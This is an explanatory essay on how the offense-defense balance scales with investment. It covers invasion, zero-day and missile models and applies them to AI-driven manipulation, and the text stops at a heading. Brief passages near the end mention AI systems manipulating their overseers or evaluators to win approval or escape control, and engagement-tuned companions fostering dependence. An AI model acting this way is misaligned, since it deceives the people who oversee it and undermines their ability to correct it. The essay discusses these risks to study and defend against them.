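# The offense-defense balance and how it scales with investment, applied to manipulation

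## What the offense-defense balance is, and what it would mean for manipulation

The offense-defense balance is how easy attacking is relative to defending. Scholars of international security developed the idea, and the earliest of them used it narrowly to mean how easily one state can capture another's territory by defeating its army. Later writers applied it to computer networks, biological weapons and AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, because each is specific to an objective, form of conflict and set of actors. For example, the balance for stealing a bank's data may differ from the balance for invading a neighboring country.

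Their paper also raised the question of how a balance changes when both sides invest more, which the older literature had mostly overlooked. This matters for manipulation because AI lowers the cost of both producing and detecting deceptive messages.

### The security dilemma and two kinds of advantage

The modern theory goes back to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). States face the security dilemma because no government stands above them, and many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. The others respond in kind, and countries that wanted only to keep what they had can end up heavily armed and afraid of each other. For example, the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid other countries' coasts. Bars on a house's windows, by contrast, protect the householder without threatening the neighbors.

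Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. When defense has the advantage, a state can make itself much safer while making others only slightly less safe, and states that are content with their borders can all be fairly safe at once. Beliefs about the balance also matter. Before the First World War, most European leaders expected whoever attacked to win quickly and easily, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage.

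The offense-defense balance is a matter of degree. Van Evera (1998) wrote in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he used "offense dominant" to mean only that attacking is easier than usual. Likewise, the balance in fraud or propaganda can shift toward the attacker while most attempts still fail.

Jervis also separated a question about cost from one about timing. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer mostly affects arms races. If fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense, a state can offset a rival's extra $100 million with $50 million, the rival needs at most $25 million to respond, and the race dies out. The second question is whether striking first gives a state an advantage, given the forces both sides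 already have. This mostly affects crises, because if it does, each side has reason to fear that the other will strike first.

Cost and timing interact, as an example from Van Evera shows. Suppose a surprise attack turns a state's two-to-one inferiority into a two-to-one superiority. That is enough for conquest if conquest takes a 1.5-to-one advantage, but the surprise gains the state little if conquest takes three-to-one. Even so, most later theorists treat first-strike advantage as a separate concept, and the work on scaling concerns only cost.

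### Two cost ratios and a hidden assumption

Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes the balance as the amount a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense. In his 1995 example, which Garfinkel and Dafoe quote, the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that invests $1 million in defending itself. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, give a similar definition, the cost of the forces an attacker requires to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

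The two definitions are not equivalent. If the balance is a fixed 3:1, then the ratio alone settles who wins. Three million dollars of offense just offsets $1 million of defense, so $6 million must offset $2 million, and $300 million must offset $100 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that nothing guarantees this. The ratio that Glaser and Kaufmann use refers to a defense of a particular size, so it could be 3:1 against a $1 million defense and 5:1 against a $2 million one. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition therefore lets the balance vary with what the defender spends, though they did not draw attention to this.

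A long wall shows why the difference matters. A wall along half a border does little to stop an attacker who can march to the gap. A wall along the whole border costs perhaps twice as much but is far more than twice as hard to overcome. Garfinkel and Dafoe draw a comparison with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern frontier. The German army avoided them in 1940 by attacking where the line did not reach, and cost seems to have been one reason France did not extend it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done noticeably better if both sides had had twice the resources, though a single counterfactual can only illustrate the point.

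Lynn-Jones had come close to the same issue when he proposed a way to measure the balance. He imagined an annual contest at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander would receive a fixed sum to buy forces and hold a position. The attacking commander would receive increasing sums until the attack succeeded every time, or in 70 or 90 percent of the exercises, and the sum required would give that year's balance. In a footnote, he suggested running the exercise with forces of different sizes to learn whether the balance varied with size, then either reporting several figures or averaging them. Averaging would suit his aim of comparing one series of numbers from year to year, but it would hide how the balance changes with scale.

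### The contest success function

Both cost ratios share a further simplification. Success is all or nothing, and it is certain once the attacker has spent enough. That suits few conflicts outside set-piece battles and hardly any attempt to change someone's mind. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore begin from a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study competition and conflict:

E[S] = F(A, D)

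Here A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S measures how far the attack succeeds. E[S] is the expected value of S, roughly its average if the same contest were repeated many times. The analyst has to choose how to measure success and investment. For an invasion, S might be the area captured, the economic value of that area, or 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. Investment might be measured in money, military capabilities, or the loss in well-being (economists say "utility") that each side accepts to compete. Money is easier to count, but utility is often what matters for strategy.

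An offense-defense balance is then a partial description of F, and Garfinkel and Dafoe define two ways of giving it. Success-from-a-ratio holds the ratio of the two investments constant and tracks how well the attacker does as the total grows. If r is the defender's investment divided by the attacker's,

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/r, D)

In a hypothetical case with equal spending (r = 1), an attacker succeeds in 20 percent of attempts when each side spends $1 million and in 35 percent when each spends $10 million. The attacker has gained from the growth in spending.

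Ratio-for-success holds the result constant instead. It is the defender's investment divided by the least that the attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of expected success, s:

ratio-for-success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

The ratio here is the defender's spending divided by the amount the attacker needs to overcome it, so a larger number means an easier attack. This is the inverse of the ratio in Lynn-Jones. If the attacker needs $3 million against a $1 million defense, the ratio is 1/3. If the attacker later needs $8 million against a $2 million defense, the ratio has fallen to 1/4, and growth has helped the defender.

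Van Evera had already suggested both metrics in words, measuring the balance by an aggressor's chance of conquering a target with comparable resources, or by the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of success. The two usually move in the same direction, so measuring one is often enough.

A constant 3:1 ratio assumes that F depends only on A divided by D, as it does in the formula F = A/(A + D). Under this formula, equal spending gives the attacker an even chance whether each side spends a thousand dollars or a billion, and neither metric changes as investment grows. Scaling is worth studying only if real contests depart from formulas of this kind. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and cyberattacks do depart from them, because growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

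### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. A doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a drug is persuading without manipulating, while a seller who invents the results, or falsely tells a frightened patient that the offer ends in ten minutes, is manipulating.

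Recent definitions are similar but draw the boundary in slightly different places. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, says that persuasion can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, emphasizes awareness. It defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behavior without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief.

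These tests can disagree. Someone may know that a caller is playing on guilt and still give in, so the tactic gets around their judgment without escaping their notice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The dispute affects experiments, because researchers can measure whether opinions moved but must judge separately whether the message used unfair means. It also affects defenses, because blocking all persuasion would block teaching and honest argument too.

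### Who attacks, who defends, and what counts

Writers on AI use "offense-defense balance" in stricter and looser senses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cyber defense, uses it to mean the comparative investment each side needs to win. Bengio and colleagues define it more loosely as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in a given domain, and say that a shift toward defenders makes attacks costlier or less consequential. The looser definition is easier to apply, but it combines the cost of attacks with their consequences, and changes in the two can favor opposite sides. For example, if scams become cheaper to attempt while banks get better at recovering stolen money, the definition doesn't establish which side gained. To use a contest success function, an analyst has to specify which outcome is being contested.

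An "attacker" here is any source of manipulation, whether or not a person planned it. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals who talk people into sending money or sensitive information and political actors who spread extremist views. They also describe unplanned harm from AI companions, which can foster dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs when developers have tuned them to hold users' interest. In scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the system itself might manipulate its overseers. For a product tuned to maximize engagement, the attacker's investment is an ordinary development budget, and the same company may also be paying for safeguards.

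Defense is just as scattered. A person can learn to recognize common tricks and take time to check claims. A platform can run software that detects and labels synthetic content, and an AI developer can train a model to avoid manipulative output and monitor what it produces. Governments can fund education, require disclosure and hold offenders liable. None of these parties commands the others, so treating them as a single "defender" is less natural here than in a war between two states.

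*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats society as a whole as the party that AI threatens or protects. It calls an application of AI offensive if it puts society at more risk and defensive if it makes society safer. The same technology can often be used for both. A model with enough medical knowledge to write false health advice that could convince professionals can also help find subtle errors in specialized text, so one advance can raise both A and D.

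Counting society as a single defender suits a question about how common manipulation becomes, since that question concerns the whole population. But adding up all defensive effort treats it as if it protected everyone, which it may not. Filters on a social network do nothing for a pensioner whom a fraudster calls by telephone, so total defensive spending can double while that pensioner remains just as exposed.

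Successful manipulation is harder to define than the capture of a province. It might be a shift in stated opinion, a vote, a bank transfer or a lasting false belief. Many experiments use the first, asking people how far they agree with a statement before and after they read a text or talk with an AI system. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risks from leading models, counts a significant shift in opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation, without requiring proof that the means were unfair. In its experiment on reversing attitudes, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1-8 produced a larger average shift than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (3.64 against 3.25) but succeeded less often (82.2 percent against 95.5 percent). So even when success means a shift in opinion, which model is the better attacker depends on whether S is the size of the shift or the chance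 of one.

Investment takes at least four forms: money, computing power, skill and attention. Counting only computing power would mislead because, as Bengio and colleagues note, getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it. Attention matters most on the defender's side. Individuals defend themselves mainly by spending time and by doubting what they are told, and doubt does harm when the warning is true or a relative's plea is genuine. Of the measures that Garfinkel and Dafoe list, lost utility probably fits this kind of defense best, but it is also the one that doesn't appear in a budget.

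The model's conclusions also depend on whether S is the chance that a single attempt succeeds or the number of successes across a whole society, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose attackers double their spending and send twice as many messages of the same quality, while defenders double theirs and cut the success rate of each message by a quarter. Each message is less likely to work, but the number of successful manipulations rises by half. To keep that number from rising, defenders would have to cut the success rate by at least half. Their task would be different if attackers spent the extra money on better messages instead.

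Doubling also assumes that there is some investment to double. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that, in cybersecurity, a company that invests nothing doesn't benefit from a result that favors defense at high investment. With that caveat, the question for manipulation is whether F(2A, 2D) is greater or less than F(A, D), where S is the number of successes across society. In other words, if everyone who manipulates people and everyone who protects them doubled their investment, would successful manipulations become more or less common?

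## How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, for cases where growing investment helps first the attacker and then the defender. They derive this pattern from two simplified models, one of ground invasions and one of software flaws, and identify the features that produce it. For manipulation, those features matter more than the models, because a domain that lacks one of them may keep favoring the attacker however much both sides invest.

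### Ground invasions

An older, military version of the idea comes from the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart, who argued in 1960 that larger armies on both sides could greatly benefit the defender. Below a certain density of troops, a front has weak stretches, and an attacker can mass its forces opposite one and break through. John Mearsheimer and others later used the argument to estimate how many troops NATO needed to repel a Soviet invasion.

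Garfinkel and Dafoe reduce the problem to a few quantities. A front has N points where the attacker might strike. The defender cannot tell which ones the attacker will choose, so its best plan is to spread its force D evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker's best plan is to fill as many points as it can to the maximum practical concentration, M. There is such a maximum because tightly packed troops get in each other's way and suffer more from artillery. Defenders also fight from cover, so the attacker must outnumber them at a point by some ratio B to break through there. A common rule of thumb puts B at three. Success S is the size of the force that gets through, and its expected value is

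E[S] = the sum, over points i = 1 to N, of max{0, aᵢ − B × min{M, D/N}}

where aᵢ = max{0, min{M, A − M × (i − 1)}}

The term aᵢ is the attacking force at point i. It equals M at each point in turn until the attacker runs out of troops. Each unit of defenders stops B units of attackers, and any attackers left over get through.

Suppose there are ten points, the breakthrough ratio is 2:1 and the maximum concentration is one unit. If each side has three units, the defender has 0.3 at every point, which is enough to stop 0.6. The attacker sends one unit to each of three points, and 0.4 gets through at each, for a total of 1.2. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at every point. That stops a full unit, the most the attacker can send to any point, so nothing gets through.

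In this example, five units of defense stop an attacker of any size. The attacker cannot put more than one unit at any point, so attacking units beyond the fifth add nothing. The result depends heavily on that limit. If armies could put any number of units at one point, the attacker would send its whole force to a single point, and at equal strength 80 percent of it would get through, however large both armies grew.

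More detailed models give the same pattern. Stephen Biddle and colleagues built one in 1991 with several dozen parameters, and it predicted that as forces grow, the growth helps the attacker at first and then hurts it. Garfinkel and Dafoe also relaxed their assumptions, for example by letting reinforcements arrive during the battle, and the basic mechanism still held.

The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate how the balance can shift as both sides invest more. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, which forced the German army to spread out along the coast. This gave the Allies a large local advantage, but they still suffered several times the defenders' casualties. They were also near the limit of how many troops they could usefully concentrate, with serious congestion on Sword Beach. If both armies had been far larger, Germany could have defended every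 plausible landing site more easily. If both had been far smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland.

### Software flaws

The other model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found but the program's developers and users don't know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, exploited four of them in Windows.

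In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether it was worthwhile for defenders to look for software flaws. If a program has many flaws, the ones that defenders find and fix are unlikely to be the ones that attackers find. Defenders' searches would then barely reduce the supply of flaws available to attackers, and if both sides searched more, the balance would shift strongly toward attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, Rescorla's argument holds when investment is low, but not when it is high.

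They assume that a system contains N flaws and that nobody adds new ones during the contest. Each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is then

E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

The number of zero-days the attacker holds is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker holds 1.6 zero-days when each side's effort is 2, and 2.5 when it is 5. The number falls back to 1.6 at an effort of 8, and to zero at 10, when the defender has found every flaw.

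Ratio-for-success rises and then falls in the same way. To hold one zero-day on average, the attacker needs an effort of 1.25 against a defense of 2, 2 against 5, and 5 against 8. The ratio of the defender's effort to the attacker's therefore rises from 1.6 to 2.5, then falls back to 1.6.

The formula also shows that when both sides invest equally, doubling their investment increases the number of zero-days if each was finding less than a third of the flaws, and reduces it if each was finding more than a third. If each side goes from finding 2 of 10 flaws to finding 4, the number of zero-days rises from 1.6 to 2.4, and going from 4 to 8 brings it back to 1.6. So even in a domain with OD-scaling, predicting which side the next doubling will help requires knowing how much of the attack surface the defender already covers.

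The attacker gains at first only because it finds more flaws. The share of those flaws that the defender has missed shrinks from the start, and is 80 percent at an effort of 2, 50 percent at 5 and 20 percent at 8. The invasion example works the same way, with the share of the attacking force that gets through falling from 80 percent with one unit on each side to 40 percent with three.

A defender who puts in less effort than the attackers is more exposed before saturation. If attackers put in four times the defender's effort, they hold 7.5 of the ten flaws at the peak, compared with 2.5 when efforts are equal. The number still falls to zero if the defender eventually finds every flaw.

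### Four conditions for a rise and fall

Garfinkel and Dafoe then describe both models as cases of a more general one. The defender has an attack surface, the set of points or methods through which an attack can come. Each side invests to gain coverage of these points, up to some maximum at each. A local contest success function gives the result at each point, and another rule combines these results to determine how successful the whole attack is. In an invasion, the points are places along the front, and coverage is the number of troops there. With software, the points are flaws, and a side covers a flaw by finding it.

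Four conditions are together sufficient for OD-scaling:

- Local defense superiority: an attack at a point that the defender fully covers achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender fully covers every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to achieve something at one or more points, because it covers them much better than the defender does.
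- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it achieves almost nothing at every point, and it achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

With no investment there is no attack, so the attacker's success starts at zero. As investment grows, gap exploitation lets the attacker succeed somewhere, and by aggregative success that is enough for the attack as a whole to achieve something. At high investment, the defender covers every point (defensive saturation), and an attack on a covered point achieves almost nothing (local defense superiority). By aggregative success, the attacker's overall success must then fall back toward zero.

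The argument doesn't establish where the turn comes. A domain could satisfy all four conditions and still need a thousand times today's investment to reach saturation, in which case the attacker would gain from growth throughout any period of practical interest. Nor does the argument guarantee a single, smooth rise and fall. In the invasion example, 1.2 units get through when each side has two, only 1.04 when each has 2.4, and 1.2 again when each has three, because the attacker gains little from extra troops until it can nearly fill another point.

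"Almost nothing" is also a hard standard to meet when the attack surface is large. If a million fully covered points each still give the attacker a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the attacker can expect a hundred successes. This matters little for software, where a good fix stops an exploit completely, but it matters a good deal for defenses that only lower the odds, as most training and warnings do.

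The general model is also limited to one round. Each side makes all its investments at once, so the model cannot represent an attacker who watches what the defender does and then adapts. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge this limitation and suspect that extra rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they have not examined this in depth.

### Missiles and drone swarms

Missile defense shows what can happen when one of the conditions fails. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that relies on interceptor missiles to stop incoming ones. They use a textbook model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, in which the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. If the attacker launches A missiles and the defender D interceptors, the expected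 number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

When A and D are equal, the exponent is 1 whatever their size, so the number of hits grows in proportion to the number of missiles. If every surviving missile hits (Q = 1) and interceptors work nine times in ten (P = 0.9), ten interceptors against ten missiles let one through on average, and a hundred against a hundred let ten through.

To keep the expected number of hits at one, the defender must increase its spending faster than the attacker does. It needs 10 interceptors against 10 missiles, 200 against 100, and 3,000 against 1,000. Ratio-for-success therefore climbs from 1 to 2 to 3, which again means attacking gets easier as investment grows.

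Three of the four conditions hold. A missile that the defender intercepts does no damage, the total number of hits is the sum of the hits along each path, and interceptors sometimes miss, which leaves gaps. The missing condition is defensive saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could in practice put enough interceptors in the air to block every path, because the interceptors would interfere with one another and might hit friendly forces. They conclude that missile defense probably favors the attacker at every scale.

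The table gives expected success at equal investment, using the same parameters as before. The columns use different units, so only the way their values rise or fall is comparable.

| Investment by each side | Invasion: units that get through | Software: zero-days held | Missiles: hits on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
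| 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A software patch closes a flaw to every attacker for as long as it stays in place. If each unit of defense permanently removes part of a fixed attack surface, the attacker eventually has nothing left to exploit. An interceptor can stop only one missile. When defenses work one-for-one like this and sometimes fail, the failures accumulate as both sides invest more.

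Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling plausible but far from certain for drone swarms. Analysts have imagined an attacker sending millions of cheap explosive drones at a group of warships, with a swarm of defending drones as the main protection. This resembles missile defense, but drones can hover in one region, coordinate their movements and engage several attackers in turn, so defenders might be able to fill the airspace around a target in a way that interceptors cannot.

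### Three ways technology moves a balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways technology can change an offense-defense balance. It can introduce a new form of conflict, as computers did when they made cyberattacks possible. It can change the character of an existing form, so that the same investments lead to a different result. Machine guns and barbed wire had done this to ground warfare by the First World War. And it can change the quantity that each side invests, either by making both sides richer or by making their tools cheaper and more powerful. In the contest success function, a change in character alters F, while a change in quantity alters only A and D.

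Earlier writers were thinking mainly about armies, so they could reasonably neglect quantity, since better technology does not directly multiply the number of soldiers. But it does multiply the amount of software that someone can search for flaws, because running another copy of a program often costs very little, and that cost tends to fall with the price of computing power. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to affect the offense-defense balance strongly by increasing quantity, even though it will also change the character of many conflicts.

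Changes in quantity may also be easier to forecast than qualitative changes. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a shorter article by the same two authors for a general audience, compares the invention of the dreadnought battleship with the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them. The invention was a qualitative change, and such changes are hard to foresee because armed forces discover the tactics that suit a new weapon partly by trial and error. The effects of having more of a familiar weapon may be more regular. The article presents OD-scaling as one such regularity, but allows that AI's largest effect might still come from a qualitative change that nobody has foreseen.

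Their example of AI increasing quantity was automated tools for finding software flaws, and later events support it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified 271 vulnerabilities that Firefox's developers fixed in a single release. An earlier collaboration with a weaker model had led to fixes for 22. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed across all software in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. These figures show how much searching has grown, but not which side has gained, because public counts leave out the flaws that attackers find and keep to themselves.

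### When both sides find the same flaws

The software model assumes that the attacker's discoveries are unrelated to the defender's. If they overlap more than chance would predict, the defender does better. Suppose each side finds five of ten flaws. If they search independently, the defender also finds about half of the attacker's five, which leaves the attacker with about 2.5 zero-days. If both run the same tool and it finds the same five flaws, the attacker has none.

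The case for paying outsiders to report flaws depends largely on how often attackers and defenders find the same ones. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, points out that an already discovered flaw does harm only if attackers rediscover it before users have the patch. Finding and fixing flaws would accomplish little if rediscovery almost never happened, as Rescorla feared, but each fix takes more away from attackers as rediscovery becomes more common.

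Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that discoveries made by highly optimized tools might be more correlated than those made by people, who search in more varied ways. There is some sign of this at curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says he receives duplicate reports because more than one person runs the same tools. These duplicates come from people who report what they find, so they are only indirect evidence about attackers. But a criminal who runs the same tool on the same code will presumably find many of the same flaws.

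Automation therefore has two effects that can work against each other. Finding more flaws helps attackers while the defender's coverage is low, and more overlap between what the two sides find helps defenders at any level of coverage. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term result ambiguous for this reason. The overlap also depends on who has the tools, so a defender with only public tools gains little from it against an attacker who has a better private tool or pays experts to look where the tools are weak. Mozilla similarly says that when skilled people could find flaws that automated tools could not, an attacker could spend months of expert time finding just one. Mozilla thinks AI is closing that gap, because it has seen no kind of flaw that people can find and the model cannot.

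### Whether the flaws run out

Defensive saturation requires a finite attack surface, or at least one that the defender can finish covering. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use a model of discovery that doesn't assume this. The same paper has models of phishing and of the race to install patches, but the discovery model is the one that bears on saturation. The rate at which searchers find new flaws declines as

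rate = C × n^(−α)

where n is the number of attempts so far. With a steady rate of attempts, n can also stand for weeks of searching. C is roughly the initial rate of discovery. The exponent α measures how quickly each further flaw gets harder to find. A small α describes a creative searcher who keeps finding new kinds of flaw after the easy ones are gone.

Adding up this rate from week T₁ to week T₂ gives the total number of flaws found:

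total = C / (1 − α) × (T₂^(1−α) − T₁^(1−α))

The behavior of the total depends on whether α is above or below 1. If it is above 1, the rate falls so fast that the total approaches a ceiling. If it is below 1, the total keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly. (At exactly 1 the formula does not apply, but the total still grows without limit.)

Lohn and Jackson take their estimates from earlier studies. For a simple kind of automated fuzzing, which feeds a program randomly altered inputs until it crashes, α was between 2 and 4. For human bug hunters taken together, α was about 0.4 and C was about 6. The human figures give a total of about 97 flaws from week 1 to week 52, and 416 over ten years. A fuzzer with an α of 3 and Lohn and Jackson's estimated C of 85.5 finds 42 flaws within ten weeks and never reaches 43. The human hunters overtake it after about 16 weeks.

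The model separates speed from creativity, which people often combine when they talk about better AI. A system that works ten times as fast as the human hunters, with the same α, finds about 970 flaws in its first year. A more creative system, which starts at the human rate but has a tenth of the α, finds about 271. However, it slows down so little that its weekly rate overtakes the faster system's after eleven or twelve years. Lohn and Jackson conclude that speed is more useful to a developer who wants to remove flaws before releasing a program. Creativity could be counterproductive for security, because it would keep turning up new flaws for defenders to manage and attackers to exploit.

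This seriously challenges defensive saturation but does not refute it. Lohn and Jackson say that the real number of flaws cannot be infinite and that discovery must eventually slow. Their model also counts everything a searcher finds, without tracking whether the other side has found it too. If attackers and defenders both find the easy flaws first, their discoveries will overlap, and the total found could keep growing while the number of zero-days stays small.

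The estimate of 0.4 is also less direct than it looks. It comes from a 2016 paper by Maillart, Zhao and colleagues. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* analyzed 35 programs on HackerOne, a website where organizations pay researchers for reporting flaws, and measured how the weekly number of rewarded discoveries fell after each program began. Part of that fall came from researchers leaving for newer programs, where flaws were easier to find. The rate might have stayed higher if the number of researchers had stayed constant, so the figure may exaggerate how quickly flaws become scarce. It may instead understate this, because organizations presumably kept changing their software, and some of the later discoveries could have been flaws introduced after the program began.

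Maillart and colleagues also found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, but that the total grew faster than the number of researchers. They explain this by differences in skill and outlook, which lead each person to notice flaws that others miss. At the scale of those programs, then, more searching was nowhere near exhausting the supply of flaws.

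Mozilla reached the opposite conclusion about AI, writing that "the defects are finite" and that developers would finally be able to find them all. It reasoned that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could understand it, which limits how strange its flaws can be. It also said that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen from the model. But Mozilla warned that programs written largely by AI may become too complex for people to understand, so that flaws grow more obscure as quickly as the tools for finding them improve.

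The evidence from 2026 does not yet show saturation. Finding 271 flaws in one of the most carefully defended programs suggests that earlier defenders had covered much less of its attack surface than they might have hoped. In October, Stenberg wrote that the rate of reports to curl was not slowing, even though curl is among the most heavily audited programs. Both facts are consistent with either a large but finite supply of flaws or an endless one. It would be evidence for saturation if new discoveries kept falling despite continued searching with better tools, but neither project had reported such a decline.

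In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) doubts that defenders could ever fix every security flaw. Whether a behavior counts as a flaw depends on what people want the program to do and who they want to have access, and no specification captures that completely. Modern programs also depend on other organizations' systems, whose code the defenders cannot see. On this view, even a perfect search of their own code would leave part of the attack surface uncovered.

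### When the attack surface grows

Even if the supply of flaws is finite at any moment, people keep adding to it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* says that new features, changes by suppliers and new employees all give attackers new opportunities, and that security fixes can also introduce flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly expect automated discovery to favor defense decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

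Suppose the number of flaws grows in step with investment, so that each side always finds half of them. Under their formula, the attacker holds 2.5 zero-days when there are ten flaws, 5 when there are twenty, and 25 when there are a hundred. The attacker's success then rises in proportion to investment, just as with missiles, even though every patch works and lasts.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove more general results in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They consider a defender who tests an AI system in rounds and repairs the weaknesses found, such as prompts that get around its safeguards. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each unrepaired attack has at least probability ε of being found in every round, and repairs work and last. Then the defender will eventually cover all N attacks with probability 1, and the probability that any remain after t rounds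 is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

If ε stays the same, the number of rounds this bound requires grows slowly with the size of the surface. When ε is 1 percent, 1,152 rounds are enough to be 99 percent sure of covering a thousand attacks, and 1,843 are enough for a million. But testers with limited time may be less likely to find any particular attack when there are more of them. If they can try only one attack per round, chosen at random from a million, ε is one in a million and the bound requires about 18 million rounds.

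Assumptions about repair matter just as much. Further training can weaken a language model's earlier protections, so old attacks may start working again. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that organizations increasingly release software with known flaws they have decided not to fix, and that these flaws disproportionately require expensive redesign.

Majumdar and Chavan show that a weaker guarantee still holds on a surface that grows without end. The defender eventually covers each particular attack, but some attack may remain uncovered at every moment. For example, if a defender removes one attack per round, in order, from an endless list, each attack is eventually removed but the list is never empty. This guarantee helps the defender little, because an attacker can use whichever attack still works.

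Having more points to defend can also weaken the defense of each. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI across several attack surfaces. If what the defender learns on one surface doesn't help on the others, adding surfaces spreads its effort thinner, until that effort barely changes the chance of a breach. If every warning sign on one surface improves detection on all the others, the number of surfaces no longer matters. This correlation between surfaces is different from an overlap between the two sides' discoveries, but it also favors the defender. Bono adds that organizations are likely to share too little of this information, because most of the benefit goes to others.

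In Bono's model the attacker's investment also erodes the defender's tools, for example when attackers learn to evade a new detector. The more the defender has deployed, the more the attacker gains by eroding it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have no such effect, since a patched flaw stays patched whatever the attacker spends. With erosion, higher defensive spending can prompt attackers to spend more as well, though a strong defense is still possible.

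### Applying the conditions to people

Garfinkel and Dafoe did not apply their theory to manipulation, but they listed social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) as a case for future work, along with blockades, pathogens and terrorism. Extending the theory to people requires first deciding what the points on the attack surface are.

If each point is a tactic, such as a call that imitates a relative in trouble, there might be few enough for the defender to cover. But if each point is a tactic used on a particular person, there are billions of them, and protecting one person may do nothing for the next. In the invasion model, the defender wins at scale partly because the attacker can put only so much force at one place. Persuasion would have a similar limit if further effort directed at the same person eventually stopped helping the attacker.

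Different defenses against manipulation may also scale differently. A telephone network that blocks calls from faked numbers protects all its customers from that tactic at once, much as a software patch does. A fact-checker who answers rumors one by one has more work with each new rumor, like a ship that must fire interceptors at each incoming missile. If each rumor gets one rebuttal and a tenth of rebuttals fail, then with ten times as many of both, ten times as many rumors go unrefuted.

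## The case that defense eventually saturates manipulation

In the most optimistic view, defenses against manipulation could come to work more like software patches than like fact-checking, because people are vulnerable to a limited number of techniques, AI can help find them, and defenders can learn to block each one before manipulators use it widely.

The most detailed version of this argument comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, who drew many of the ideas from another researcher, Carl Shulman. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (Davidson 2022) proposes using AI to find techniques that manipulate people and then building defenses against them, much as AI can be trained to find flaws in software so that they can be patched. Davidson is mainly concerned with AI systems that manipulate the people who train and supervise them. If a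 system can talk its evaluators into approving bad work, training will reward it for that, and a system trying to escape human control might manipulate people to do it. A catalog of manipulation techniques could also help against scams and propaganda.

### From technique to detector

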